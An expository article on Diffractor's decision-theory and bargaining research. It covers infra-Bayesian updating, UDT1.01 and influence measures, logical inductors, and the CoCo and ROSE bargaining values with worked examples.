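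Suppose that one distribution gave the action a probability of 0.2 and another gave it 0.8. If the ruled-out histories count as 0, the updated measures have weights of 0.2 and 0.8, with no added constants. The first can never be worth more than 0.2, so the distribution that gave the action the lower probability tends to determine the worst case. If the ruled-out histories count as 1, the added constants are 0.8 and 0.2, and the distribution that gave the action the higher probability tends to determine the worst case instead. Diffractor argues that counting them as 1 is the sensible choice. This gives the agent the maximum payoff for contradicting a history, which is the Nirvana trick. The other version of the trick uses infinity because it applies where payoffs have no upper limit.

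This way of updating also changes how an agent handles the Cosmic Ray Problem, a standard objection to evidential decision theory. An agent can go left for a utility of 0.4 or right for 0.5. Occasionally a cosmic ray flips its decision and damages its reasoning, for a utility of 0. If the agent is nearly certain that it will go left, then going right is strong evidence of a cosmic ray. An evidential reasoner therefore goes left, which keeps its belief true. The infra-Bayesian answer depends on how the hypothesis describes the agent's own choice.

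| What the hypothesis allows | Value of left | Value of right |
|---|---|---|
| One distribution: left with probability 0.999, otherwise right because of a ray | 0.4006 | 0.999 |
| Two distributions: the agent intends either left or right, and a ray flips the choice with probability 0.001 | 0.4006 | 0.5005 |
| Two distributions: left without a ray, or right with one | 0.4 | 0 |

In the first row, the agent goes right mainly because it expected not to, and it would do almost anything it had considered unlikely, including launching nuclear weapons. Diffractor concludes that an agent should have Knightian uncertainty about its own action, with at least one distribution for each option in which it takes that option. The second row then gives the intuitive answer, and in the third the agent correctly avoids going right in a world where going right does bring the rays.

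### Choosing an action or a whole policy

The Nirvana trick defines which policy is best but, like UDT, gives no practical way to find it. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) describes two versions of UDT, both due to Dai. In UDT1.0, the agent makes an observation and then picks the single action with the highest expected utility, as judged before the observation. In UDT1.1, it picks the best complete policy at the start and then follows it.

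Dai made the change because of a case in which two copies of an agent have to act differently. Omega numbers the copies 1 and 2 and lets each choose option A or option B. Each copy gets $10 if their choices differ and nothing if they match. A copy that considers only its own action has no reason to favour either option, and since both copies reason alike, both may choose A. A policy such as "A if I am number 1, B if I am number 2" ensures that their choices differ.

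Diffractor describes the versions of an agent in different situations as players in a game who all have the same goal. Even in such a game, an equilibrium can be worse than the best joint plan. For example, if two copies each toss a coin, neither can do better by changing its own choice, but each earns only $5 on average. A reader of the first UDT1.01 post thought that UDT had always involved finding the best overall policy. Dai explained that the original version had left this out, on the assumption that good individual choices would together produce the best policy.

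### Local affineness

UDT1.1 requires an extreme amount of computation. Suppose an agent has two actions and two possible observations at each of *n* steps. It may then have to act in any of 2^*n* − 1 situations, with two options in each. A general environment can respond differently to every policy, so a full description needs a separate probability for each combination of situation and policy. Diffractor thinks this is why research on UDT had stalled. No agent could learn such a large class of environments, because one of them might reward exactly one policy and punish all the others.

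The proposed restriction is that the probability of the next observation should be an affine function of the policy, meaning a constant plus a weighted sum:

P(next observation is 1 | *h*, π) = *c*(*h*) + Σ *m*(*h*, *k*) π(*k*).

Here *h* is the current situation, the sum runs over every situation *k*, and π(*k*) is the probability that the agent takes action 1 in situation *k*. The weight *m*(*h*, *k*) doesn't depend on what the agent does elsewhere. For each *h*, a description now needs one constant, plus one weight for each situation *k*.

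| Steps | Situations | Deterministic policies | Numbers for a general environment | Numbers for a locally affine one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 128 | 896 | 56 |
| 5 | 31 | about 2.1 billion | about 67 billion | 992 |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 10^308 | about 10^311 | about 1 million |

The size falls from double-exponential to exponential. Diffractor later suggests reducing it further by having the agent track only how each future choice affects its present expected utility, without working out which other situations that choice affects. The number of values needed is then proportional to 2^*n* rather than 2^(2*n*), which is still exponential. For ten steps, this means thousands of values instead of a million.

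Few environments are exactly affine, but an agent with a guess at its own policy can take the derivative at that point and use it as an approximation for small changes to the policy.

### Influence measures and bad early commitments

The absolute values of the weights *m*(*h*, *k*) form the influence measure of *h*. If the weight for *k* is 0.03, switching the action taken at *k* changes the probability of what follows *h* by three percentage points. Diffractor introduced these measures to study a common worry about UDT, that an agent which chooses its policy at the start will remain bound by mistakes it made when it knew little.

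A rough test is to compare the probability of reaching a situation with the influence that a choice there has on the start of time. If the probability is much higher, the agent will mostly try to make its present situation go well. If the influence is higher, it will mostly defer to its earliest self. In an environment that punishes any departure from a fixed plan, influence is high everywhere, so no amount of evidence will stop an agent that believes in that environment from deferring to its earliest self. But if the formula above always gives genuine probabilities, the influences on any one situation can add up to at most 1, which prevents this problem. The approximation by derivatives does not always give genuine probabilities, so the problem can still occur there.

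Affine probabilities don't make the best policy easy to find. In Diffractor's Surprise Game, an agent can take a safe reward of 0.5 or fight a monster, and winning is worth 1 and losing 0. The monster is prepared, and wins, with the same probability *p* that the agent fights. The expected utility is

0.5(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.5 + 0.5*p* − *p*²,

which is highest at *p* = 1/4, with a value of 9/16. The probabilities are affine in *p*, but the utility isn't.

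Diffractor proposes that the agent use the derivative to see which action it should take slightly more often, and then take that action. The agent fights if it believes *p* is below 1/4 and plays safe if it believes *p* is above 1/4. No fixed belief is accurate for such an agent, as with the contrarian whose behaviour jumps at one half. But if a logical inductor supplies the beliefs, its estimates should hover around 1/4, and the agent fights about a quarter of the time without randomizing. In larger problems this procedure finds a local optimum, where no small change helps. Diffractor expects local optima to be good enough in practice because similar methods work well in other problems with very many variables, but has not proved this.

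### Why no policy can plan for everything

A plannable observation is one the agent's policy covers in advance, such as the sight of a full box. To write the policy, the agent has to estimate things like how much an action would help or what it is likely to do in other situations. These estimates affect its choice, so they are observations too, but the policy has no entry for them. Diffractor calls them unplanned observations.

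The agent could plan for its estimates too, but it would then need a much larger policy, and writing that policy would require new estimates about how to respond to the old ones. This never ends, because an agent has to compute something to choose a policy, and the results come too late for the policy to cover them. Diffractor concludes that an agent has to learn from experience how to be updateless.

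An agent that sees a number before choosing can do at least as well on average as one that must choose first, provided that nobody else is reacting to its policy. UDT1.01 is meant to use unplanned observations without doing worse than a simple advance commitment that ignores them. Diffractor obtained it by applying the Surprise Game method to whole algorithms rather than single actions. Diffractor claims that, whatever mixture of algorithms an agent currently runs in a situation, adding a little UDT1.01 helps at least as much as adding a little of any other algorithm, but calls the assumptions behind this result "concerningly strong".

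### What the UDT1.01 rule adds up

UDT1.01 scores an action by adding four groups of terms. The causal terms cover the action's effects on the future, which the agent evaluates using its current beliefs.

The retrocausal terms cover effects on the agent's own past. In Parfit's Hitchhiker, a driver who can predict the agent's behavior rescues it from a desert only if it will pay $10,000 in town. Once in town, the agent knows it is safe, so its current beliefs give it no reason to pay. UDT1.01 instead uses the beliefs the agent had in the desert, when its rescue depended on whether it would pay.

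The acausal terms cover branches that didn't happen, as in counterfactual mugging. For these, the agent uses the beliefs of the latest version of itself that didn't yet know how the coin would land. An earlier self would know less and would have preferred to leave the decision until later.

The last group was not in Diffractor's first attempt and emerged from the derivation. It corrects for mistakes that a past self expected a later self to make. For example, an opponent might be able to see a commitment made today but not predict a decision made tomorrow. Committing today then has an extra benefit, which tomorrow's self will overlook if it considers only what its own decision can achieve.

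None of these terms is an absolute rule. An agent can break a promise that seemed worth keeping to save one life if it unexpectedly finds that the whole world is at stake. The first three groups resemble the parts of an updated infra-Bayesian hypothesis, which consists of what happens from now on, how likely the agent was to get here, and how much it expected to receive otherwise.

Diffractor planned to present the algorithm itself in the eighth post, one of the five that have not appeared. Readers therefore have a description of UDT1.01 and the claim that it is optimal, but not the full formula or the proof.

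### Asking an earlier self a new question

An agent that defers to its past beliefs needs to know what they were, even about situations its past self never considered. In the fifth post, Diffractor proposes storing the past self as a procedure that can answer new questions rather than as a list of opinions. The past self's implicit beliefs are the answers this procedure would give.

An ordinary logical inductor can't do this. It runs a market in which traders bet on mathematical statements, and the prices serve as probabilities. Each day the traders can name only a limited number of statements, while the number of possible questions about the agent's situations grows exponentially. Any price may also depend on any other, so the market has to set them all at once. If traders could bet on infinitely many statements, the market would have to solve an infinite fixed-point problem and couldn't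 check whether any trader had overspent.

Diffractor's solution sorts the statements by length onto the floors of an infinite hotel. Traders start on the ground floor with money from a bank and carry it upwards. When they bet on a statement, they can see only that day's and earlier prices, on the same floor or lower ones. On each floor they decide how much to spend, how much to leave there for the next day and how much to carry up. Finding any price then requires solving only a finite number of finite problems, so one can compute years later what the market's prices would have been on a given day.

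This lets the past self do some new thinking, which could defeat the purpose. In counterlogical mugging, Omega asks for $10 because the trillionth digit of π is even, and says it would have paid $100 had the digit been odd, but only to an agent that would pay in the even case. A past self that could compute the digit would refuse. Diffractor therefore limits the thinking time to a multiple of the question's length. This is far too short to compute the trillionth digit, so the agent pays. But it is long enough to see that 206,892,346 is even, so the agent would refuse a similar offer based on that number's parity.

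One commenter thought that computation was irrelevant, and that what matters is whether Omega really didn't know the digit and would have paid. An agent should care about both, but even one that fully trusts Omega has to decide which of its mathematical beliefs to set aside. The limit on thinking time is one way to decide.

Diffractor could not get the modified inductor to work inside UDT1.01. One argument for the algorithm relies on traders using the prices of long statements to correct those of short ones, which they cannot do in the hotel. A trader can also push a price to an extreme with a fraction of a cent, so prices could overstate how much a choice influences the past and lock in bad commitments. Auctions might prevent this, because bidders would have to put down a lot of money for every such claim, but Diffractor had not worked out how to run them. Beliefs about extremely long statements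 will also be unreliable under any version of the scheme, because traders who bet on them must wait so long to get their money back that they are rarely active.

The beliefs of an ordinary logical inductor settle over time, but Diffractor also proved that an agent holding the final beliefs from the start would not satisfy the definition of a logical inductor, because some trader could make unlimited profits against it. One forum member found this troubling because it seemed odd that perfected beliefs should be exploitable. Another replied that logical inductors still allow for progress in a different way, because they eventually learn to trust their future beliefs more than their current ones.

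## Bargaining without rewarding threats: the CoCo and ROSE values

Players who can gain by working together still have to agree on how to share the gain. Each player's share usually depends on what would happen if they failed to agree, so everyone has a reason to make that outcome worse for the others. In the 2022 posts on bargaining, Diffractor looks for a rule that removes most of this incentive.

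Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, use the example of two hot-dog sellers who each choose between a beach with 200 customers and an airport with 80. Seller 1 makes $3 per customer and Seller 2 makes $1, and they split the customers equally if they go to the same place.

| | Seller 2 at the airport | Seller 2 at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| Seller 1 at the airport | $120, $40 | $240, $200 |
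| Seller 1 at the beach | $600, $80 | $300, $100 |

Each seller earns more at the beach whatever the other does, so without an agreement they make $300 and $100 respectively. If Seller 2 went to the airport instead, they would make a combined $680.

### The Nash, Shapley and CoCo solutions

John Nash's bargaining solution starts from a threat point (*t*₁, *t*₂), which is what the players get if they don't agree. It picks the outcome that maximizes (*u*₁ − *t*₁)(*u*₂ − *t*₂). If the sellers can't pay each other and the threat point is ($300, $100), they should toss a coin to decide who has the beach alone, which gives them $420 and $140 on average. Nash later added a stage in which the players choose their threats, knowing that his solution will then apply.

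Deleting options nobody would use never changes the result of Nash's solution. Diffractor calls this "extremely baffling", because a player could lose every option that favors it, and so lose its bargaining chips, without doing any worse. One reader defended the property because it makes the result depend less on how the game is described.

The Shapley value divides what a group earns together. Each member gets the amount by which its arrival raises the group's earnings, averaged over every order in which the members could join. For example, suppose a factory makes $1 per worker, but only if its owner takes part. With ten workers, the owner gets $5 and each worker gets 50 cents. A reader of the first post worked out that if there are two owners and both must take part, they get $3.33 each, or $6.67 together. The reader found it worrying that splitting one owner into two raises the owners'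 share.

The CoCo (cooperative-competitive) value assumes transferable utility, which means that players can pay each other in a currency they all value linearly. Kalai and Kalai split any two-player game into a game with shared payoffs and a zero-sum game:

(*U*₁, *U*₂) = ((*U*₁ + *U*₂)/2, (*U*₁ + *U*₂)/2) + ((*U*₁ − *U*₂)/2, (*U*₂ − *U*₁)/2).

Each player gets half of the largest possible total, plus its maximin value in the zero-sum game. For the hot-dog sellers, this is $340 each, plus $100 for Seller 1 and minus $100 for Seller 2. Seller 1 has the beach alone and pays Seller 2 $160, which leaves them with $440 and $240. When side payments are possible, all the major earlier solutions agree on this division. *Cooperative Equilibrium* (2014) describes another solution of the same form, which combines the largest total payoff with the players' minimax values.

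### How the three fit together

The first two posts of *Unifying Bargaining*, as the sequence is called, show that all three solutions are special cases of one idea. The Shapley value of player *i* can be rewritten as

Σ [(*n* − *s*)! (*s* − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S*) − *v*(everyone else)],

where the sum runs over every coalition *S* that contains *i*, *s* is the size of *S*, *n* is the number of players and *v* is what a coalition can earn. If *v*(*S*) − *v*(everyone else) is instead the result of a zero-sum fight between *S* and the other players, the formula gives the CoCo value for any number of players. *Cooperative networks and Hodge-Shapley value* (2022) discusses a related value due to Kohlberg and Neyman, which also depends on how much power each coalition has to threaten the rest.

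Diffractor extends this to games without money by inventing a currency. Suppose the players are considering an outcome where no change can help one of them without hurting another, and giving Alice one more unit of utility would take three from Bob. Alice's units cost three coins each and Bob's cost one. The players can express their payoffs in coins, work out the CoCo value and convert the result back into utility. If the outcome favors Alice heavily, the calculation usually has her pay Bob, and because his utility costs less per unit, he ends up with more than any combination of actions could provide. But for some outcomes the calculation returns the outcome it started from, so no payment is needed and it doesn't matter that the coins are imaginary.

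In pure bargaining games, where nothing happens unless everyone agrees, this procedure gives Nash's solution. Diffractor then found that the economist John Harsanyi had reached the same general solution in 1963 by extending Nash's method to games without a fixed threat point. Diffractor proved that the two definitions are equivalent, so Harsanyi's proof that such outcomes exist also applies to Diffractor's definition, under Harsanyi's assumptions.

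### What is wrong with CoCo

The second post ends with a criticism of the solution it derives. Suppose you gain an option that costs you nothing and that the other player would pay $1,000 to avoid. In the zero-sum game, your payoff is half the difference between your utility and theirs, so the new option is worth $500 to you even if you never use it. Everyone therefore has a reason to invent worse and worse ways of hurting the others.

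Kosoy doubted that this was a real problem. She argued that the result looks ugly partly because of empathy, which is already part of people's utility functions, and partly because morality reflects a bargain people have already made, and imagining these threats feels like discarding that bargain and starting again. Neither reason shows that CoCo is the wrong ideal. This may explain why the result looks ugly, but Diffractor also objects to the incentives CoCo creates. Selfish players who expect to use it benefit from building weapons before they start bargaining.

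Kalai and Kalai showed that CoCo is the only rule that satisfies five axioms, so any alternative has to break at least one. Diffractor rejects the axiom that gaining an action never makes a player worse off. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If your car has no steering wheel, a sensible opponent swerves. If you then gain the ability to swerve, your opponent can demand that you use it some of the time, and you do worse. Similarly, you might pay a lot to someone who was locked into firing a weapon at you through bad luck, but that doesn't mean you should pay someone who could choose not to fire.

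In the third post, Diffractor proposes a different threat point, a correlated equilibrium, in which a shared random signal recommends an action to each player and nobody gains by ignoring the recommendation. If talks fail, both players then do something they actually want to do. The players split any gains over this point equally. Diffractor considers this unsatisfactory because a game can have many correlated equilibria, and because it is unclear what a coalition would earn when there are more than two players.

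One commenter objected that CoCo's threats needn't be bluffs, because an updateless agent could commit to driving straight if bargaining fails and would then do it. The commenter also argued that players could gain by changing their own preferences beforehand to move the equilibrium, but conceded that this argument was weak. They suggested basing the threat point on what actually happens when negotiations break down.

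### ROSE when only one player acts

The fourth post, published in September 2022, begins with a simple case in which Bob chooses an action and all Alice can do is pay him. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Bob's action | Bob gets | Alice gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $41 | $10 | $51 |
| Y | $20 | $60 | $80 |
| Z (a threat) | $30 | −$100 | −$70 |

All the rules below have Bob choose Y, which gives the largest total, but they disagree about how much Alice should pay him.

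| Rule | Bob and Alice without Z | Bob and Alice with Z |
|---|---|---|
| CoCo | $55.50, $24.50 | $105, −$25 |
| Equal split from Bob's favorite action | $55.50, $24.50 | $55.50, $24.50 |
| ROSE | $41, $39 | $41, $39 |

Under CoCo, Z adds $49.50 to Bob's share, although using it would cost him $11 compared with X. The correlated-equilibrium proposal reduces to the second rule when only Bob acts. Z doesn't affect Bob's share under that rule here, but the share can change abruptly. If Z paid Bob $41.01 instead of $30, it would become his favorite action and his share would jump to about $110.50. Under ROSE, Alice pays Bob just enough to make Y as good for him as his favorite action, so the same change would raise his share by only one cent.

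Diffractor proves that ROSE is the only rule for this one-sided case that satisfies five axioms. The axioms require that each player gets at least its maximin value and that the players never waste money. Buttons that only destroy utility and actions that duplicate others must not affect the result, and gaining an action must never make Bob worse off. Diffractor rejected this last axiom in general, but here Alice can respond to Bob's options only by paying him.

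With the numbers above, the proof goes like this:

1. Give Bob only Y and a special button that pays him $41 and Alice $39. Bob can guarantee himself $41. Alice can guarantee herself $39 by refusing to pay. The largest total is $80, so they must get exactly these amounts.
2. Give Bob buttons that destroy any amount of either player's utility, up to a limit. By the axiom about such buttons, nothing changes.
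3. Add X and Z. Bob could already produce X by pressing the special button and destroying $29 of Alice's utility, and he could produce Z by destroying $11 of his own and $139 of hers. Both are duplicates, so nothing changes.
4. Remove the special button and the destruction buttons. Bob has lost actions, so he can't get more than $41, but he can still guarantee $41 by choosing X. Since the players don't waste money, Alice gets the remaining $39.

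### When both players can act

With two active players, it matters who commits first. In Chicken, two drivers who both refuse to give in to threats will crash. Diffractor's solution is to work out the outcome with each player going first, then average the two.

The first player commits to a strategy, which may be random. The second can see the probabilities but not the result of the randomization. The first player then pays the second just enough to maximize their total payoff instead of the second player's own. If player 1 goes first with strategy ν, it can extract

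*S*₁(ν) = max *E*[*U*₁ + *U*₂] − max *E*[*U*₂],

where both maxima are over player 2's responses to ν. The second player can then guarantee the first this amount in return for switching to the best overall plan, and keep whatever is left. If *M* is the largest possible total, player 1's ROSE value is

½*M* + ½[max *S*₁ − max *S*₂].

This is the average of what player 1 gets by going first, max *S*₁, and by going second, *M* − max *S*₂.

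In the hot-dog game, if Seller 1 goes first, it commits to the beach. Seller 2 could earn $100 there, so Seller 1 pays it $20 to go to the airport and keeps $580. If Seller 2 goes first and commits to the beach, it can pay Seller 1 $60 to leave and keep $140. Seller 1 then offers to pay Seller 2 enough to make the same $140 at the airport, which leaves Seller 1 with $540. Averaging the two cases gives ROSE values of $560 for Seller 1 and $120 for Seller 2, compared with $440 and $240 under CoCo. CoCo's threat point in this game is the ordinary equilibrium, so ROSE can give a very different division from CoCo even when nobody is making malicious threats.

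A button that destroys the other player's utility doesn't help under ROSE, because it lowers both terms in *S*₁ by the same amount.

Another way to read the formula builds on a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong. Suppose Bob thinks $100 should be split equally, but Alice offers him only $40. If he accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, Alice expects slightly less than $50, so she gains nothing by being greedy, and they still usually reach a deal. Similarly, each hot-dog seller can refuse to let the other get more than it would when going second. This caps the sellers at $540 and $100, and splitting the remaining $40 equally gives the ROSE values.

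Diffractor later extended the uniqueness proof to this case, but thought the axioms it needed were not obvious enough to be fully satisfying.

### The bomb and the random order

CoCo extends to more than two players by treating coalitions as single players and then taking Shapley values. Diffractor tried the same with ROSE and found that the result can give a player less than that player could guarantee alone. In Diffractor's example, the players are a bomb and several people who share a house with it. If the bomb explodes, everyone gets zero. If it doesn't, the bomb gets −1 and the residents get much more than zero. The bomb can guarantee itself zero by exploding, so the residents should pay it a dollar not to.

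But no coalition gains by including the bomb. Whichever side includes it has to compensate it, so the bomb lowers a coalition's value by 1 when it joins, unless it joins first or last. With nine residents, its Shapley value is −0.8, so it does better by exploding.

Diffractor's solution, Random-Order Surplus Extraction (ROSE), ranks all the players in a random order, from the first to commit to the last, instead of dividing them into two sides. The amount that a group at the front of the order can extract is what it could get together with the next player, minus what that player must receive to join. The calculation starts with the last player and works backwards. In each order, a player gets the amount it adds to what the players ahead of it can extract, and its ROSE value is the average of this amount over all orders.

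In every order, each player gets at least its maximin value and at most the highest payoff it could get in the original game without side payments. Both limits are zero for the bomb, so it gets zero and has no reason to explode. Like the Shapley value, ROSE divides the largest possible total, treats identical players equally and gives nothing to a player who has no effect on the game and no stake in it. The players' shares don't depend on how much utility they can destroy with unconditional buttons.

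### Do ROSE equilibria exist?

The imaginary currency can be used with other rules too. Given an outcome, one can express everyone's payoffs in its currency, apply the chosen rule and convert the result back. If this returns the same outcome, Diffractor calls that outcome a general equilibrium. A general equilibrium is therefore a fixed point, so the obvious way to prove that one exists is to use a fixed-point theorem.

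The usual fixed-point theorems don't apply, because the mapping Diffractor needs outputs sets that aren't convex. But bending or stretching a space can make a convex set non-convex without removing any fixed points, which Diffractor took as a hint that ordinary convexity wasn't essential. A 1991 paper by Horvath generalizes convexity by assigning every finite group of points a "hull", which can have any shape that can be shrunk continuously to a single point. A set then counts as convex if it contains the hull of every finite group of its points. Fixed-point theorems still hold with this definition, and after a lot of work Diffractor used them to prove existence for any rule that meets six conditions.

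ROSE fails the sixth. Converting coins back into utility means dividing by the player's price in coins, which can be zero. The theorem handles this by giving every player the power to hand out tiny benefits to others. If a player still earns something for these benefits as its price approaches zero, its converted payoff grows without limit. No such outcome can be an equilibrium, so the proof can ignore these cases. Under ROSE, however, the others pay the player only the minimum needed for its help. This payment also shrinks to zero, so the division becomes zero over zero. The post therefore doesn't prove that every game has a ROSE equilibrium, although Diffractor hoped that most of the argument could be saved.

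### Conditional threats, multiple answers and a baker

ROSE resists only threats that do the same damage whatever the other player does. If Alice finds an action that ruins every response Bob might make except the ones that favor her, she can extract more when she goes first, because Bob's alternatives are worse. Diffractor acknowledges this but says the reward depends on how much Alice gains from her threat, not on how much it hurts Bob. If a threat would make her $10 better off and Bob $100 worse off, he can pay her $10 not to use it. If both players develop such threats as far as possible, the result approaches a coin toss over who gets their favorite outcome.

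One reader thought it was right to reward some conditional threats. If you can defend your gold against a thief, your defense makes stealing worse for the thief, and we should want the thief to take that into account. Diffractor said in the comments that an earlier candidate rule had failed, and that a new one provably avoided the conditional-threat problem but still needed a lot of work. The bargaining posts don't include the new rule.

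A bargaining game can also have several ROSE points, so the players may disagree about which one to choose. Diffractor suggests that they use ROSE to bargain over the choice, and then over each new disagreement. Every round should improve what they can fall back on, until only tiny amounts remain in dispute. Diffractor has not proved that this works. When a reader asked what would stop a stubborn player from threatening everything over the last tiny amount, Diffractor replied that you can't prevent this but can make sure the player doesn't profit from it.

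Every ROSE point is at least as good for both players as tossing a coin to decide who gets their favorite outcome, among those the other player wouldn't walk away from. Nash's solution doesn't guarantee this. Making the threat point worse doesn't change a ROSE point unless the old threat point was limiting what a player could demand.

A third objection concerns a baker who has already spent $1 on ingredients and can now either give Alice the loaf or throw it away. Under ROSE, Alice pays one cent. The reader who raised this suggested that Alice and the baker agree on a price before he bakes. If Alice is certain to want the loaf, she can commit to paying $1.01. If there is only an even chance that she will want it, she can promise to pay $2.02 if she does. But Diffractor also says that when two people bargain over a sale, ROSE puts the price halfway between their limits. The baker's price is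 low because he can't hold out for more in the game as described, so anyone using ROSE has to decide carefully which moves to include.

### Reception

LessWrong's moderators curated the first post, marking it as especially recommended. The curator found the results beautiful but not immediately practical. On the Effective Altruism Forum, MinusGix recommended the sequence to people working on moral parliaments, which divide influence among competing ethical views. LessWrong's tag page for *values handshakes*, deals in which agents merge their goals, lists the ROSE post. One reviewer wondered whether ROSE could determine the weight of each agent's goals in such a deal. Another forum member thought ROSE had little to do with decision theory as such and mainly offered a norm for impartial bargaining or an obvious point for strangers to agree on.

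Researchers have continued to develop solutions based on threats. *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (2023) extends CoCo to many-player games that move between states. One extension calculates the division separately at each state. It can give players unequal shares even when no coalition has a threat over the whole game, because a player who can steer the game towards valuable states gains bargaining power along the way.
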